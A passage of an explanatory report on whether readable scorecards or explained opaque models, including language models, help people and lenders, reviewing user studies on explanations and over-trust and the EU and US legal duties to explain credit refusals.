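People estimated prices much better with any version of the model than with none. But they would have done better still by copying the two-feature model, which was off by only about $178,000 on the New York apartments. People who saw the short formula strayed from the model's predictions about as much as people with the hidden eight-feature model did, with a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations. In the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates didn't reflect this, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

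### Missing the extra bathrooms

People who saw the model's formula stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who didn't, by about $37,000 in the first experiment and $7,000 in the second, where the model's price was $150,000. The researchers had expected the formula to help people correct the price, since anyone who reads "$350,000 × bathrooms" can work out what went wrong. These effects are about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, much smaller than the improvement in guessing the model's predictions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports that people with the visible two-feature formula in the first experiment estimated $1.48 million on average, just below the model's $1.5 million.

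Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors suggest two possible reasons. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. People gave their own estimates with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who knew the formula had correctly guessed a very high number. Those who didn't tended to assume the model would allow for the odd layout, so the guess on their screen was lower. The other is information overload. People reading a formula have less attention left for the apartment and may not notice that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom.

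In the third experiment, 1,000 new people estimated all 12 prices before they heard about any model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model with the "weight of advice":

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway, so their weight of advice is 0.5. The weight of advice was not significantly different for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. This time, people who saw a formula were also about as good at correcting the model's predictions for unusual apartments as people who didn't. Making an estimate first may have protected them, but this experiment also left out the step of guessing the model's prediction, so it doesn't show which change mattered.

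The fourth experiment, with 800 people, also left out the guessing step. It used only two-feature models and added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a red message pointing out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the inflated prices, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. With the message, this difference disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment. For the smaller one, it fell by about half, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

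Nobody in this experiment had guessed the model's prediction, so anchoring on such a guess can't explain why the formula did harm. Overload is the better explanation, and the message was an easy remedy that improved estimates whether or not people could see the formula. Similarly, a lender could have software flag unusual applications and ask the loan officer for her own view before showing her the score.

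The experiments tested one kind of formula on one task. People with the two-feature model also knew six facts about each apartment that the model didn't use, and they may have distrusted it for that reason. People might trust a scorecard more if it used all the facts they have, but it would also be longer, and the long visible formula gave the worst results.

### Predicting a model from an explanation

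A lender that keeps an opaque model can give the loan officer only an explanation of it, such as a LIME formula. Hase and Bansal (*Evaluating Explainable AI*, 2020) tested whether such explanations help people predict what a model will do. Their participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The study used two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

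The students predicted the networks' outputs, saw explanations from one of five methods, and then predicted the same outputs again. In one version of the test, the explanations were about other examples. In the other, students saw an explanation of the original input and predicted what the network would do with an edited copy. The researchers made sure the networks were wrong on half the inputs, so a student couldn't succeed just by knowing the right answer.

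On the income records, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. On the film reviews, it raised accuracy by one point, from about 63%. Explanations that showed a similar known example raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on edited inputs, but didn't help in the other version of the test. The paper makes 20 such comparisons, grouping the same data by type of input and by type of test, and only the gains of 11 and nearly 10 points were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result. But so few students took part that the tests could easily have missed real gains.

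A list of word weights can fail to show which changes would alter a prediction. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, then switched to negative when the researchers replaced three words. LIME had given those words tiny weights, so a student who trusted its explanation would have expected no change.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) got a more encouraging result with prose explanations. People saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a changed version, such as one with "car" replaced by "sports car". GPT-4's own explanations made these predictions more accurate, though the size of the gain depended on how the researchers had changed the question. This fits what Mayne and colleagues found with language models as observers.

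*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell and colleagues, 2022) compared explained models with readable ones, which neither earlier experiment did, on two public-policy problems. The researchers asked people to predict a model's output, name its most important feature, and say how well they understood it. The opaque models were about as explainable as the readable ones, and the researchers suggest that extra information about a model may have confused people. The eight-feature apartment formula seems to have confused people in the same way.

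### Feeling that one understands

Most people think they know how a zip or a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it in detail. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review for DARPA's explainable AI programme, lists it among the ways people fail to understand. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading its explanations, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), people consistently become less confident in their understanding when researchers ask them to apply it.

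Hase and Bansal's students also had trouble judging which explanations helped them. They rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the network had given its answer, but higher ratings did not clearly go with better predictions. On film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating of the five methods, 4.8, although it had raised accuracy by only one percentage point. A software company that asks loan officers whether they like its explanations will therefore learn little about whether the explanations work. It would do better to have the officers predict the model's decisions on a few new loan applications.

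People can also understand more than they think they do. The same survey mentions a study in which showing people a model's inner workings improved their measured understanding but had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood it. In a loan experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that participants who saw counterfactual explanations reported lower understanding of the AI's information than those who got its advice without an explanation. The participants were making the lending decisions, so the result doesn't count against giving such explanations to loan applicants.

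### Accepting advice that is wrong

Many studies had reported that people decide better when an AI system explains its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in nearly all of these studies the system was much more accurate than the people, and would have done better alone than with them. In one study of loan defaults, for example, people with explained advice closed 68% of the gap between their own performance and the model's. In such studies, anything that persuades people to copy the model will improve their decisions, whether or not it helps them understand.

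Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from law-school admission tests. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either alone. People who also saw the words behind the AI's answer, highlighted by LIME, were right 88% of the time.

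Explanations, even those written by a person, brought no significant improvement on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people reject the AI's mistakes. People working alone judged most of those reviews correctly, so participants may have learned to be wary of the AI.

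People liked the explanations more than the results justified. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when it came with highlights chosen by a person, versus 57% when it showed only its confidence. A loan officer might likewise welcome highlighted words in an application without getting better at spotting a wrong refusal.

### When a language model writes the explanation

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding an explanation made people more likely to adopt a language model's answer, whether or not the answer was correct. They also became more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. In free-form comments, 28 participants said they had rejected the model's answer when it came without an explanation.

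*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that making explanations longer was enough to make people more confident in the answers of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both models are old, but the finding is more about readers than models. People did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt, and were less confident when an explanation included "I am not sure". The experiments didn't compare well-written explanations with clumsy ones that made the same points, so they don't show the effect of fluency on its own.

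*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an argument about science or mathematics but would struggle to solve problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each group had 25 people. The share of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

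| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides really improve judgement. Their figures don't fully support this. People who saw the full chain of thought made as many correct judgements as those who saw arguments on both sides. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47%) among people who saw no explanation. Each group judged only 100 wrong answers,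 so a rise from 53% to 58% could easily be due to chance.

The two-sided arguments are still promising, because people who saw them accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. A lender could ask a language model for the best case for approving an application and the best case for refusing it. But Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar, highlighting the words that supported each of the two most likely answers, and found no significant improvement.

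Not every experiment finds that explanations increase trust. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), people's stated trust in a language model that makes plans depended on whether the plans were correct, and adding explanations made no significant difference. People may be able to see that a plan fails without an explanation, but they often can't check a language model's answer to an exam question.

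*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that a language model's explanations raised accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25% among 20 volunteers who answered 12 questions that involved judging trustworthiness. The study was small, and it has a problem that Bansal and colleagues identified. If the model was usually right, the volunteers would have done better by believing it, whatever its explanations contained.

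Some of this disagreement comes from what researchers measure. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found that user studies are often inconsistent on trust, understanding and task performance. Researchers who measure only trust can count it as a success when people believe a wrong answer.

### Would a loan officer do better?

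Most of these participants were lay people doing short tasks for a few dollars. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, participants spent about 17 seconds on each review. A loan officer knows her subject, works with the same scorecard for years and has to answer for her decisions. She would probably notice an absurd income figure more often than an online worker notices an extra bathroom. She might also learn over the years where the scorecard tends to fail, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

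The evidence on experts is thin, but it doesn't suggest that expertise solves the problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists trusted SHAP and a type of readable model too much and misused both. Bansal and colleagues list a study in which anaesthetists predicted the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with advice and explanations from a model, while the model alone scored 0.81. As with lay people, the advice helped, but the anaesthetists would have done slightly better by following it every time.

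Whether a readable model helps a person may depend as much on her goal as on her knowledge. The researchers who ran the apartment experiments were looking for flaws and had time to find them. They saw from the visible formula that each bathroom added $350,000 and designed an apartment to exploit this weakness, which they say would have been harder with a hidden formula. The participants saw the same formula, but they were trying to price an apartment. A developer who audits a scorecard is in the researchers' position, so the participants' poor results are weak evidence of how useful a readable model would be to him. A loan officer with a queue of applicants is more like the participants.

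A bank could test its loan officers on old applications whose outcomes it knows, including some whose scores were badly wrong. It could show half the officers the whole scorecard and the other half only the score, then compare how many of the wrong scores each group corrected.

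## What explanation does the law require, and does it favour simpler models?

EU law and US credit law both require a lender to tell refused applicants the actual reasons for the decision. Neither requires the lender to use a simple model, but those reasons are much easier to give with a readable rule than with a language model.

### What an applicant can demand in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it seriously affects them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 allows such decisions in some cases, such as when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. The applicant can then give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article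 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A lender can't escape these duties just by having an employee sign the letter. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. But Article 22 probably doesn't apply if a loan officer really weighs the whole file.

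The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, not in its articles, and lawyers long disagreed about whether the right existed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had reached that rating, it told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

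The Vienna court hearing her case appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. He also wanted her to have a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so she could check the agency's account.

The Court of Justice, however, held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would meet this standard. The agency could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

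The Court ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a rule that made trade secrets normally grounds for refusing a request.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, which would have let the woman test the explanation herself. An applicant may therefore get a clear explanation that he can't verify without help from an authority or a court.

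Under the ruling, even a readable model can need an explanation. A card with four lines of points is hardly a "complex" formula, but the lender would still have to say in plain language how it applied to the applicant. The results from people who saw an eight-feature formula in the apartment experiment show why this requirement is sensible.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU AI Act regulates systems according to their use, and it lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk unless the purpose is to detect fraud. Article 86 entitles someone seriously affected by a decision based on such a system to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right reaches further than the GDPR because it also covers decisions in which a loan officer made the final choice. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

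Other articles impose duties before anyone complains. Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output. Article 26 requires the lender to tell applicants that it is using such a system. Neither article requires the model to be simple, and a supplier could try to comply with a post hoc explanation tool.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed part of this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Credit assessment is among the uses affected, according to National Law Review.

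| Duty | Original date | Date for credit scoring now |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier makes the output interpretable (Article 13) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Lender tells applicants about the system (Article 26) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Lender explains the decision on request (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but its practical effect is unclear |

For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the Article 13 duty starts on 2 August 2028. The Article 26 duty to tell people about the system doesn't cover those products.

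The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date stayed the same. But an applicant may be unable to rely on Article 86 before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender can therefore argue that no credit model is high-risk yet. The applicant can reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which already includes credit.

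The lender has a better argument in the amended Article 111. If a high-risk system was in service before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every credit model now in use, and for private lenders the exemption has no end date. The preamble extends the exemption to new copies of the same system. If this favours any kind of model, it favours one that a lender can leave unchanged for years, more likely a scorecard than a language model. The applicant keeps his rights under the GDPR in any case.

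### Specific reasons in the United States

American credit law gives applicants less insight into the model but is more specific about the letter they receive. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to notify applicants of its decision. If it refuses them credit, it must either give the main reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that the lender can't just say that an applicant failed to reach the required score.

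Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a main reason. The lender must name the factor even if its connection with repayment is obscure, as with the age of a car, but doesn't have to explain how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, "length of residence" is enough, without saying that the residence was too short.

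For scoring systems, the interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and the refused applicant has 78 points (all the numbers are invented):

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
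|---|---|---|---|
| Debts compared with income | 8 | 32 | 15 |
| Time in present job | 15 | 25 | 24 |
| Late payments | 35 | 28 | 26 |
| Income | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Total | 78 | 103 | 82 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant falls 24 points short on debts and 10 on time in his job. Compared with all applicants, he falls 7 points short on debts and 9 on time in his job. Both methods are lawful, but his biggest problem is debts under the first and time in his job under the second. So even a perfectly readable model doesn't settle which reason should come first.

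For a scorecard that adds up points, the comparison with all applicants gives exactly the SHAP values, provided that SHAP fills in missing features from the same pool of applicants. The CFPB accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. With a scorecard, a lender can check this similarity by subtraction. A language model that reads the whole file doesn't assign points to separate factors, so the lender has nothing to compare the SHAP ranking with.

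The CFPB used to address complex models directly. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, a 2022 CFPB circular said that a lender can't excuse missing reasons by saying its technology is too opaque to understand. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using AI may not rely on a sample checklist if its reasons are not the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. RegReport's *Acting CFPB head Vought rescinds 67 guidance documents issued since 2011* (2025) quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

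The duty remains, because the circulars only interpreted it. According to the CFPB, the appendix to Regulation B still says that ticking the closest reason on the form is not enough if the lender used a different one. The official interpretation makes no exception for opaque models.

A separate change matters more for audits. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that since 21 July 2026 the regulation has expressly excluded the "effects test", under which a neutral rule could be unlawful because it hurt one group more than another. An auditor who finds that a model uses postcodes in a way that mostly harms Black applicants therefore has a weaker case under this regulation. Bowen and colleagues changed only the applicant's stated race. A test like theirs checks whether otherwise identical people are treated differently, so it doesn't depend on the effects test.

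### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a lender's language model refuses the applicant who earns 48,000 and owes 31,000. The lender can explain the decision with a SHAP ranking, the model's own generated explanation, or an explanation of a proxy model that takes less compute to run. The lender could instead have used a readable scoring rule to make the decision.

| Explanation | Does it give the reasons actually applied? | Can the applicant contest it? | Can an auditor check it? |
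|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP ranking | It estimates them | He can correct a listed fact, but may not know what would reverse the decision | Yes, with access to the same model |
| Model's own account | Perhaps | Easily, but he may be disputing the wrong reason | Only by testing its claims on the model |
| Proxy explanation | Not unless tests on the lender's model confirm it | He may be disputing the wrong reason | Only by comparing it with the lender's model |
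| Readable rule that made the decision | Yes | Yes, if he sees his points and the pass mark | Yes, by repeating the calculation |

The SHAP ranking suits the American letter better than the European explanation, because Regulation B requires only a list of factors, without any account of how they worked. But if another attribution method ranks the credit grade above the debts, a lender that chooses its method afterwards can also choose which reason to give. An auditor should insist that the lender fix the method and its settings in advance.

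The language model's own account of its decision is the easiest of the three explanations to understand, and the easiest to send without checking. If the branch manager's remark decided the outcome and the account lists only debts, a lender that sends it has omitted a main reason. Regulation B forbids that, however sensible the letter sounds.

Explaining a decision through a proxy model has the weakest legal position. The "equal weighting" that Dun & Bradstreet described apparently led to a different result from the one the phone operator received. The Court of Justice said that if so, the agency had to explain how it had reached the *actual* result. A lender that explains Qwen when GPT-4o made the decision has the same problem, even if both models refused the application. So does a lender that fits a readable scorecard to a language model's past decisions and uses it only to write letters.

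The lender can improve any of these three explanations by changing the fact it cites and rerunning the application through the model. "You would have been approved with debts of 20,000" is then a tested statement of the kind the Court said might be enough. It can still mislead, because the model might also have approved the applicant if he had lived at a different address. An auditor therefore has to choose some of the changes herself.

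The readable rule passes all three tests, but only for the part of the decision it covers. If a language model supplies the answer "unstable employment", the applicant can see that this answer lowered his score, but not how the model reached it. American law provides a partial remedy when a loan officer is also involved, because the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed. If his score was high enough but the officer then refused him, the lender must give him the officer's reasons.

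### What bank supervisors say about complexity

Bank supervisors have a different concern, that a bank may lose money on a model it doesn't understand. In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity, and that more complex models need more rigorous testing. This gives banks a mild incentive to choose simpler models.

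But the guidance also accepts post hoc methods. Where evaluating the theory behind a model isn't practical, a bank may use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

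Rudin's argument applies to those interpretability measures, because a bank that validates an opaque model with SHAP relies on a second model that may be wrong. A bank could answer that complexity is only one source of risk. The guidance also lists poor data and doubtful assumptions, and a scorecard can have both problems. The bank could add that a simpler model may be less accurate, though the simple models were about as accurate as the complex ones on the FICO records.

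The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies call new and rapidly evolving. A bank therefore has advice on validating a LightGBM model that scores loans, but not on validating a language model that reads the applications. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must sort out many of the difficulties themselves. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative AI and AI agents are still subject to general risk-management expectations, and that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

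Until then, a bank could compare models, as the guidance suggests, and report how well a scorecard does on the same applications, as Rudin proposed.
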